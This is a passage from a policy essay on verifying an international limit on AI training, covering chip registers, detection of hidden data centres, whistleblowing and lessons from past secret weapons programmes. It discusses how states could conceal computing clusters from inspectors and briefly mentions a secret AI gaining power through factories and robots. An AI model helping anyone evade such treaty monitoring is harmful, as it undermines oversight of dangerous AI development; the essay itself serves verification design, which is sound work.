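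At present foreigners see little of this. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check what happened to exported chipmaking machines. According to a congressional letter that the House committee quotes, a visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and security personnel escort the visitors. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because so little information is public. Work in Taiwan could not fill this gap, so China would have to admit inspectors to its own factories.

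### What a trial inventory would settle

Supporters of a cap can reasonably infer that new chips can be tracked as long as production stays this concentrated. Sceptics can point out that smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents despite a government's efforts to stop them. The disagreement is mostly about older chips and China, and some of it could be tested by experiment.

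The United States could start with one year's Nvidia chips and a few willing cloud companies. Auditors would match serial numbers from the packaging plant to the assembler's records, the owner's register and the machines in the data centre. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

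Sampling can't find chips that were never registered, so the organisers should also test for those. They could secretly divert a few hundred chips before the audit and see whether the auditors notice the gap in the factory and shipping records. In a second trial, they could try to identify a thousand buyers from Epoch's "Other" category, to check whether Koopmanschap and Barten are right that most of this group is traceable.

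The most useful result would be the share of chips that stay unexplained when nobody is cheating, because of lost paperwork, bankrupt owners and machines sold for scrap. If that share were 1% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, 500,000 would be unexplained, enough to hide a project of the size described in Plan A's own scenario. If it were 0.01%, only 5,000 would be unexplained, and a missing cluster of 10,000 would stand out. A trial in America would show how large a Chinese discrepancy would have to be to be suspicious, though not whether China would declare its chips honestly.

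## How large a data centre could a state hide?

Unregistered chips still need a building that uses electricity and gives off heat. A rival government can therefore search for them largely by looking for undeclared buildings, and it can start without asking permission. Its chance of finding a site depends mostly on the site's size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, while one with 100 draws about 100 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses.

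### What each method observes

The features that distinguish an AI data centre from above are its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, according to Epoch AI. A series of satellite images also shows when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the cooling the most telling feature. Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building.

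Infrared sensors pick up that heat directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because heat is difficult to mask. The sensors can also distinguish a working site from an idle one. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, concluded from a thermal review that a finished 50-megawatt building in Vineland was not running, months after its reported start date. But SynMax already knew where to look. Anyone searching a whole country would also have to tell data centres apart from other warm sites, such as foundries, bakeries and greenhouses.

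A data centre appears in electricity records as a large load that barely falls at night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. An owner who generates power on site leaves no such record, and on-site generation may come to look normal as legitimate data centres start to use it.

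Customs, sales and bank records can show that a region imports far more chips than its declared sites could use. The exporting country keeps its own records, so investigators can often manage without the importer's. If a state makes the chips itself, there are no export records to check.

Signals intelligence is of limited help in finding a hidden data centre. The distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the modest traffic that leaves it would be a weak signal at best. Intercepting messages between people discussing the project is probably more likely to expose it. Ground sensors can detect the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful only once investigators suspect a particular site.

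| Method | What it observes | Does it need the inspected state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations | No |
| Satellite infrared | Waste heat | No |
| Drones and aircraft | The same features in closer detail | Yes, for access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | Yes, unless spies obtain them |
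| Customs, sales and bank records | Movements of chips and money | Only for records held in that state |
| Building permits and company documents | Location, size, owner | Only if they are not public |
| Signals intelligence | Communications to and from a site | No |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | In practice yes, because they must be close |
| Whistleblowers | What staff, contractors and neighbours know | No, though the state can punish them |
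| Interviews by inspectors | What staff say under questioning | Yes |

### People who know

The last two methods in the table don't depend on the size of the cooling plant. In May 2026 current and former American officials revealed that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the country's spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a Google site with 199,000 H100-equivalents cost the same amount. The officials exposed a very large computing project without anyone having to find a building. However, they were speaking in a country with a free press, and learning that a project exists doesn't reveal its location.

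A treaty could encourage such disclosures through payments, legal protection, secure reporting channels and help across borders, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

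A military employee who blows the whistle faces worse than dismissal, and the state may physically prevent staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore also propose regular in-person interviews, so that everyone has a chance to talk and nobody stands out by asking for one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates both methods as relatively simple, with precedents to follow, but of unclear effectiveness. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

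A secret project becomes harder to hide as it grows and as it goes on. Suppose each insider has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 insiders, the chance that at least one exposes it is 22% in a year and 63% over four years. With 200 insiders, it is 63% in a year and 98% over four. The 0.5% is invented, but the trend does not depend on the exact figure. Assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure, because a security service picks people for their loyalty and frightens them all at once.

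### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well each method works on smaller sites. They consider four sizes, first assuming that the owner does not try to hide the site.

There is little doubt that a state could not hide a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would draw two and a half times as much power as the average large American data centre. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) puts that average at 39.9 megawatts.

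A site of 10,000 is only a quarter of that average. Its computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or water-cooled chillers of a kind normally used for much larger buildings. Cooling towers appear on 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres and on only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a modest hall is suspicious.

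At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre's cooling equipment no longer looks unusual. Air-cooled chillers can cool a site of this size, and buildings with central chillers contain 19% of America's commercial floor space. At 100 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but this doesn't help identify a data centre whose cooling equipment looks ordinary.

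Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellites to start missing sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. That figure is based on a site that uses about 10 megawatts, so it will rise as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Google site holds 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt today and projects about 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028. If satellites still started to miss sites below 10 megawatts by then, the largest site a state could hide from them would hold almost three times as much computing power as today. This matters less once an agreement has taken effect, provided that inspectors keep new chips out of secret sites, because a state would then be hiding old, inefficient chips.

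### How much evidence there is

Much of the case that satellites can detect data centres of about 10 megawatts comes from one project. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

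Four misses are weak evidence for a size below which the classifier fails. A classifier that could find half of such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also inconclusive, since a classifier that found 20 sites out of 20, for example, might still miss up to 14% in a larger test. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single piece of open research, and add that intelligence agencies may do better. The more serious gap is that these data centres were not disguised as something else.

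Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* catalogue covered 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch had traced 15% of the world's AI chips to known buildings. That share is weak evidence of how much a determined search could find, because Epoch looks only for large sites. Epoch warns, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

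Guidi and colleagues got further in a single country, the United States. They listed 403 large data centres, not all of them for AI, and estimated that these used between 56% and 82% of the electricity consumed by all such sites there. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how hard the machines run or how much electricity all the sites use together. Their list still appears to be well short of complete, even though American companies publish their plans and few owners are hiding anything.

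Both catalogues also began with written sources. Guidi and colleagues took their list from commercial data providers and checked it against satellite images, while Epoch searches news and permits to decide where to look in satellite images. A secret military site would produce none of these leads. The catalogues are therefore good evidence that satellites can confirm a site, but much weaker evidence that satellites can find one unaided. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right for small sites but perhaps too pessimistic for the largest.

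### False alarms

A detection method also has to avoid flagging legitimate buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Suppose investigators screen 30,000 sites with a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The false alarms would lead them to inspect about 300 innocent sites. If five of the 30,000 sites are secret AI projects and the test catches four of them, only about one alarm in 76 is genuine.

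A second, independent test can shorten the list. If it wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, the 300 false alarms fall to 15. But if it catches 80% of real projects, it will probably miss one of the four that the first test found. Investigators would then visit about 18 sites and find three of the five projects. They can reduce either wasted visits or missed projects, but would need better tests to reduce both.

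False alarms are much easier to manage for large data centres. With 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, the same 1% error rate produces 13 false alarms, and inspectors could reasonably visit every one. The method is unworkable for 100-kilowatt data centres, which have to be told apart from ordinary businesses as well as from other data centres. A 1% error rate across a million businesses would mean 10,000 visits. A rival state that suspects inspectors of spying might tolerate a dozen mistaken visits a year, but not thousands.

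### When the owner is trying to hide

A state that expects this search can make a building, its heat and its power supply less conspicuous, use front companies, and keep the staff small and closely watched. Each measure takes money and time and involves more people. A disguise that defeats one detection method may not defeat another. For example, a building that looks ordinary in photographs may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

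This is why Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be hard to hide. The range is a judgement, because no published test has measured how well searches find concealed data centres.

A state could spread hidden chips over several sites. A member of the MIRI team behind the draft treaty guessed that they would total between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents once monitoring was in place, though he said that nobody knows. He expected the total to fall as chips wore out, but knew of no good estimate of how fast.

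The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a Chinese covert effort, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is much higher than MIRI's guess, but it applies to a world with about ten times as many chips. MIRI's guess is 0.05–2.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, a range that includes the 0.1–1.4% that the AI Futures Project gives for China. This similarity is mildly reassuring, though two groups that read the same literature could easily share a mistake.

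### What a hidden site could train

The table again assumes 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100. Its last column uses 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run according to Fithian's figures.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of detection if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 289 days | 396 years |
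| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very high | 7 hours | 5 months |

The size of site a state could hide therefore matters less than the size it would need. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, investigators would have to find clusters of 1,000 chips, which could exceed the limit in a month. Satellites could not reliably identify these clusters, which look like the back of a supermarket, so enforcement would depend on chip records and informants. To stop someone from matching a 2026 frontier model from scratch, investigators would mainly have to find sites with close to 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips could also do it, but the training would take four years, giving investigators that long to find the site.

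These times are for one successful run. A real project would take longer, because developers run many experiments beforehand and some chips would fail over four years. Building the data centre would also allow more time to detect it. However, better training methods would let a hidden project match today's models with less computation.

A site of 100,000 is the difficult case, because it might stay hidden and could finish training within months. In the earlier illustration, 200 insiders would have only a 34% chance of exposing it in five months, not counting construction.

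After the Plan A scenario came out, one reader argued that governments should dismantle the chip supply chain altogether. A member of the Plan A team replied that a hidden project of about this size, with 100,000 chips, would have little advantage under Plan A because legal laboratories would have far more. In a world that had stopped making AI chips, the same project might slowly improve its methods for a decade and come close to automating AI research.

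The reader was less worried. He thought espionage had an over 70% chance of uncovering such a project, and expected that governments serious enough to destroy their own chipmaking machines would bomb it. He also argued that a secret AI would need factories and robots to turn its intelligence into power, which others would notice. Another participant answered that each country would still gain from building something slightly stronger than the treaty allowed, however much both feared AI.

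The 70% figure is one person's guess, given without a time period. Even if it is correct, the deterrence formula given earlier implies that a 70% chance of detection discourages a government only if its gain from success is less than about 2.3 times its loss from failure. A government that believed the winner would dominate the world would still go ahead. The Plan A team thought that others would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips by 2040, but it was confident of this only if lie detectors and monitoring technology had improved by then.

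### What exercises could measure

Most of these numbers are guesses because hardly anyone has tried to measure them. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both call for red-team exercises, in which one group tries to evade the system and another tries to catch the first. These exercises would cost little compared with a single large data centre.

The simplest exercise would be a blind search. Willing companies and governments would supply the locations of real data centres in each size class, mixed with factories, hospitals and warehouses. Analysts who had not seen the answers would search the area using only satellite images. The organisers would count how many data centres the analysts found and how many other buildings they wrongly flagged. If the analysts found all of 29 sites in a size class, the organisers could be 95% confident that the method detects at least 90% of comparable sites. To show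 a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the analysts would need to find all of 59 sites.

They could then repeat the search with additional evidence, such as infrared images, electricity records and customs data, to see what each contributes. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar experiment on nuclear sites. Professional imagery analysts and student researchers compared thermal satellite images with ordinary ones and with open-source research, looking for clues they would otherwise have missed.

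As a harder test of concealment, an allied government could build or adapt a modest site, disguise it as well as it can, and challenge others to find it. The searchers should not know which region the site is in, or even whether it exists, because people look harder when they know there is something to find. The organisers should record how long the search took as well as whether it succeeded, because finding a 100,000-chip site after a year would be too late to stop a five-month training run. They would have to keep the details of successful disguises secret, but could publish the detection rates.

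Interviews can also be tested. A company could give some volunteers a harmless secret about a fictitious project and a cash reward for keeping it, then let inspectors question them along with colleagues who don't know the secret. This would measure how often inspectors catch a liar and how often they accuse an honest person, but it would not reproduce the fear of prison. For a more realistic test, the United States could ask one of its intelligence agencies to find another agency's classified data centres. The second agency's staff have years of practice at keeping secrets and would face real penalties for talking.

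## What past secret weapons programmes show about detection

Until someone runs such exercises, the best evidence comes from governments that have hidden large weapons programmes. The table compares one biological programme with four countries' nuclear programmes. All four nuclear cases involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian reactors and fuel plants are not supplying a bomb programme. Every member of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept these checks.

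| Programme | What the state hid | What inspectors could visit | When it came out | How it came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Nearly 50 civilian institutes and plants, five military sites | Nothing | 1989–92, after nearly two decades in breach | Defectors | Moscow promised in 1992 to stop; the convention gained no inspectors |
| Iraq, nuclear | About 30 sites, one of them declared | Declared parts of that one site | 1991, after about a decade | Defeat in the Gulf War | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
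| Iran, Natanz | Uranium enrichment plant | Declared sites | August 2002, during construction | Opposition group, perhaps after an intelligence tip | Wider monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Iran, Fordow | Second enrichment plant | Declared sites | September 2009, before it opened | Western intelligence | The same deal |
| Syria, al-Kibar | Reactor | Declared sites | 2007, after about six years | Foreign intelligence | No new rule |
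| South Africa | Six bombs | Not the bomb programme, until 1991 | March 1993, after it had dismantled them | President's announcement | IAEA audit of its past uranium production |

### A programme that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 banned germ weapons but gave no one the right to inspect a laboratory. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was beginning a huge expansion of its own programme as it signed. Most of the work was done behind civilian fronts. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat.

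In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 64 people, giving outsiders a strong clue to the secret Soviet weapons programme. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that a Russian magazine reported later that year that there had been an explosion at the site. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and Moscow did not admit the truth for 13 years. Western governments therefore suspected a breach for a decade but could not prove it or measure its extent.

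In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. By March 1990 Britain and the United States had protested jointly, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A second senior defector followed in 1992. Yet *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 review, noted that Western experts had still not been able to visit the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

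This case shows that a closed state can keep thousands of people quiet for years, so relying on insiders to expose a secret programme is risky. If Biopreparat employed 5,000 people, there was one major defection in the first 87,500 person-years after the convention was signed. The earlier illustration of a secret AI project used a rate of one exposure per 200 person-years. At the Soviet rate, 200 insiders would have less than a 1% chance of exposing a project in four years. The true chance is probably higher, because the Soviet Union sealed its borders and many employees may not have known what their work was for. Biopreparat is also famous partly because it stayed secret for so long, so it may not be typical of secret programmes.

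### What Iraq taught the inspectors

Inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq ran part of its bomb programme in neighbouring buildings.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, which one former inspector described in a PNNL interview as "dream conditions" for verification. According to the Washington Institute, they found thirty sites with nuclear activities, only one of which Iraq had declared. Even then, the full story took years to emerge. FAS records that Iraq called its Al Atheer site a materials centre until October 1991, when it admitted that it also served the weapons programme. Iraq revealed much more about its centrifuges and the bomb's explosive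 package only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995.

American intelligence had done better than the routine inspectors. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) reports considerable evidence of an Iraqi build-up during the 1980s, but adds that the programme proved larger than anyone had believed.

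The inspectors had checked that the material Iraq declared was where Iraq said it was. They hadn't checked whether the declaration was complete, so they could have missed undeclared material at other sites.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for this gap in the rules. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most countries would find it too hard to make bomb material on their own. They also had no good way to search for hidden sites, and governments would not have let inspectors go wherever they liked.

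The IAEA's main remedy was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement it introduced on 15 May 1997, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*. A country that joins has to report its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, closed plants and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, but a government that says it cannot give access need only make a reasonable effort to offer an alternative.

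The longer list helps even if a government leaves something off it. Under the protocol, failing to report a centrifuge workshop is itself a breach, and there are few innocent reasons for it. Without the protocol, an unreported workshop might prove nothing.

A chip register has the same limitation, because visits to the data centres it lists can show that its entries are correct but not that the register is complete.

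### Who finds the undeclared sites

Iran and Syria built secret nuclear sites while subject only to the older rules, and the IAEA did not discover the sites on its own. The National Academies credit an Iranian opposition group with exposing Natanz in August 2002, but Baker is persuaded by the argument that American intelligence had already told the agency. Iran itself reported Fordow in 2009, reportedly because it had learnt that Western intelligence knew about the plant. Western governments told the agency about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

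Baker counts four countries where the IAEA has investigated facilities that proved to be undeclared. The agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it investigated Iraq after the war. None of the investigations began with the agency's own routine work.

The inspectors were still useful, because other governments may distrust an accusation that rests on one country's secret sources. Inspectors can also catch a government in a lie by questioning it. Syria told them that some suspicious material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents it was for acid filtration.

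It is harder to judge how well the Additional Protocol works. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. During that time, inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Baker counts Iran as the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under the protocol. One success in one known attempt is weak evidence, because a system that caught only half of such attempts would have a 50% chance of the same result.

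The protocol also does not quickly settle whether a country is hiding anything. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating the possibility of undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol in force. Joining is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can refuse to join, or stop implementing the protocol, as Iran did.

### Estimating the largest stock that could stay hidden

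South Africa's case shows how inspectors can check a declaration after the event. The country built six bombs in the 1980s, according to the National Academies. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, counts seven explosive devices. South Africa began dismantling them in July 1990. When the president announced this in March 1993, he also gave the IAEA the programme's history and the names of the people involved.

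The inspectors used the enrichment plant's original records to recalculate its daily output over its whole life. They concluded that South Africa had declared all its bomb-grade uranium, to within 25 kilograms. The IAEA considers that amount enough for a first bomb, so an uncertainty of about one weapon remained even though the programme was small and the government cooperated.

The National Academies turned this kind of uncertainty into an estimate of how much a cheat could hide. Suppose a country owns 100 tons of bomb material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons, with 95% confidence. They become suspicious if the country declares less than the bottom of their range. A country that wants to escape suspicion can't safely hide the full 2 tons, because it doesn't know whether the inspectors' estimate will come out high or low. If the errors follow a bell curve, its chances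 are as follows:

| Amount hidden | Share of the inspectors' margin of error | Chance of escaping suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tons | One fifth | 94% |
| 1 ton | Half | 84% |
| 2 tons | All of it | 50% |
| 3 tons | One and a half times | 16% |
| 4 tons | Twice | 2.5% |

The National Academies assumed that a country could confidently hide at most one fifth of the margin. On that basis, they judged that Russia or the United States could hide material for several hundred bombs, China, Britain or France enough for one or two dozen, and India, Pakistan or Israel enough for one or two at most. These figures cover only what accounting would miss. Spies, informants or forged records might still expose a smaller stock.

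The same method works for chips. Suppose inspectors estimate from factory and customs records that a country has two million H100-equivalents, give or take 10%. The country could confidently hide 40,000 of them, and would have an even chance of hiding 200,000. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 40,000 would take about a year to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A 10% margin would still be much more precise than current estimates, since the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips in China is more than five times the bottom.

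Koopmanschap and Barten use their figure of about a million untraceable chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is loose, because a cheat who wanted to be confident of escaping detection would have to keep the cluster far smaller.

Chips should eventually be easier to count than bomb material. Some plutonium ends up in waste, and measurements of the rest are imprecise. American records show 2.8 tons more plutonium than the country can find, or 2.5% of the total. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so a complete register could in principle be exact. Errors in chip counts come mostly from missing or false records, which may all bias the count in the same direction. The National Academies warn that this sort of bias is inevitable and hard to quantify.

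A stock of nuclear weapons is easier to hide than the production of new ones. An ordinary building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons with few staff and little traffic, so its owner might keep the secret for decades. Making new bomb material takes large plants and at least several hundred people, and the National Academies thought that others would very probably discover such an effort in time. AI chips stored in a warehouse are similarly inconspicuous until their owner switches them on.

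### Programmes missing from the record

The National Academies found that in every known case, American intelligence had learnt of a country's nuclear weapons effort well before that country had a bomb. This record is impressive, but it leaves out any programme that nobody discovered. If twenty states had tried to build a bomb and intelligence had found ten of them, a list of the known cases would still show ten successes out of ten.

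The list itself has such a gap. It covers sixteen countries but not Syria, and American officials said in 2008 that Syria had been building the al-Kibar reactor since 2001. The National Academies were therefore missing at least one secret project from their evidence when they published their conclusion in 2005. Foreign intelligence found the reactor before it began operating. The National Academies had expected infrared satellites to detect a hidden reactor by its waste heat, but a reactor gives off no such heat until it runs.

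The most informative cases are programmes that were revealed by something other than a successful search. South Africa admitted to its nuclear weapons programme, Iraq's was exposed after it lost a war, and Libya disclosed its own under diplomatic pressure. Foreign governments had already suspected all three. In 1977, for instance, a Soviet satellite found an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. This suggests that few nuclear programmes escape suspicion. But three cases are a very small sample, and an enforcer also needs to know how big a secret project is, which outsiders got wrong in Iraq.

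Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and new leaders often expose what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI. A government could secretly use an advanced model for espionage, weapons design or further AI research, and might lose its advantage by revealing the model. Israel and South Africa show that even nuclear states do not always announce their weapons promptly.

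### Uranium, germs and chips

Whether this record is a good guide to AI depends largely on what each kind of programme leaves for others to find.

| | Nuclear | Biological | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Very little, because cultures grow from small samples | Chips |
| Physical traces | Radioactive gases and particles, heat | Few, unless there is an accident | Heat and electricity use |
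| Lawful uses of the equipment | Power, research, medicine | Vaccines, medicines, food | Almost any kind of computing |
| Specialised suppliers | Many, in several countries | Few needed | A handful of chip factories and toolmakers |
| Can the owner copy the result? | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, as a file |

A large AI training site can be as visible as a nuclear plant, or more so. By the National Academies' figures, a reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a data centre with 250,000 H100-equivalents. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for ten bombs needs only about 300 kilowatts, as much as about 300 H100s. Foreign governments still found out about the centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow. So a site that uses little power can still be discovered if people talk or investigators can follow the purchases.

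Suppliers may be an even better source of leads in AI, because so few companies make the chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a plant's design against the finished building. At a data centre, this could reveal hidden rooms with space for undeclared chips. For undeclared buildings, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points to existing methods of detecting underground construction, but expresses doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

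Inspectors looking for secret AI training would have no nuclear material to test for, and this would hamper them most once they reached a suspect site. Uranium particles can incriminate a government even after it has removed the equipment, as in Iran. An empty computer hall might still have heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but these would not show whether anyone had trained a model there. Inspectors would need to arrive while the chips were still in place, or find records or witnesses.

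AI is more like biology because chips have many lawful uses. A secret training project could pass for a cloud business, much as Biopreparat passed for a drug company. An agreement can remove part of this cover by requiring every large cluster to be declared, whatever its purpose. Failure to declare a cluster would then itself be evidence of a breach, as omissions are under the Additional Protocol.

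### How far the nuclear record supports optimism

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, is cautiously optimistic about verification. The strongest verification system in each of the three main types of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. The study concludes that, with the right preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI training would mostly pose problems of a kind that states have managed before. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that can grow. Cost need not be an obstacle, since Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the IAEA's verification work, which cost about $150 million in 2022.

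However, the study focuses on using built-in features to check chips whose location inspectors know. For hidden sites, the nuclear record mainly shows that intelligence agencies can find them and that inspectors can confirm what the agencies suspect.

Pessimists can point out that the Additional Protocol arrived six years after the world learnt how much inspectors had missed in Iraq. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this delay is typical. They say that tools for detecting nuclear programmes improve in bursts after a crisis, while commercial technology that helps to hide them improves steadily. Their model uses invented starting values and is not a forecast, but several of the historical cases fit the pattern.

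Detection that would have been early enough in the nuclear cases could easily be too late for AI. Building a bomb took years, so nuclear inspectors could cope with slow reforms. Natanz was exposed before Iran had made a significant amount of highly enriched uranium, which left time for negotiations. A large hidden data centre could finish a frontier training run within months, and its owner could copy the model to other sites before inspectors arrived.

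This complicates Baker's advice to begin with a limited system. Nuclear inspections did grow that way, from research reactors to all declared plants and eventually to undeclared ones. But Baker reports that the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, whereas new powers that needed each country's ratification took years longer and are still not universal. Inspections under an AI agreement could start with a few large data centres, but it would be wise for the original text to include the right to search undeclared sites.

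## Can military data centres be inspected without exposing their secrets?

A right to search undeclared sites would achieve little if it excluded military bases, as existing AI laws tend to do. Even without a legal exemption, inspectors would face the dilemma described earlier, that information which reassures a rival may also help it. This dilemma is worst in data centres that handle intelligence work.

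### What existing law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. Recital 24 explains that national security remains the sole responsibility of member states and that public international law is a better framework for AI used in war. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, as does a military system later used for civilian work. But the Act doesn't cover an army's use of a civilian system for defence.

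Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The Act mostly regulates products, but a training cap has to apply during that earlier stage.

The 2024 convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has similar gaps. It does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever kind of organisation does the work.

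The limits of such exemptions are not always clear. The AI Act leaves national security, but not public security, to governments, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the two are hard to distinguish. Inspectors could face the same argument over this distinction at every site.

The United States regulates military AI mainly through the Pentagon's own policies and contracts. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't limit training. The White House accord applies only to companies. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing of models by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency is part of the Defense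 Department, so its tests are not an outside check on the military. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These terms cover the military's use of finished models and don't limit how large a model anyone may train.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. They do not cover an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public, as an army normally would.

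If a training cap contained a similar exemption, a government could openly build a data centre with 100,000 H100s, call it a defence project and pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours without breaking any rule. Private laboratories could do the work as contractors, because the European exclusions depend on a system's purpose, not on who builds it. Each government would also expect the other to use the exemption, and would have a reason to place its own chips under it. MIRI's draft treaty has the better approach, since its ban binds governments as well as everyone in their territory.

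A narrower exemption might be safe. A treaty could apply the cap only to training and let armed forces use permitted models however they liked. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that the chips were not training anything above the limit, and would not need to know which targets or intercepted messages a model was analysing.

### Frontier models in the armed forces

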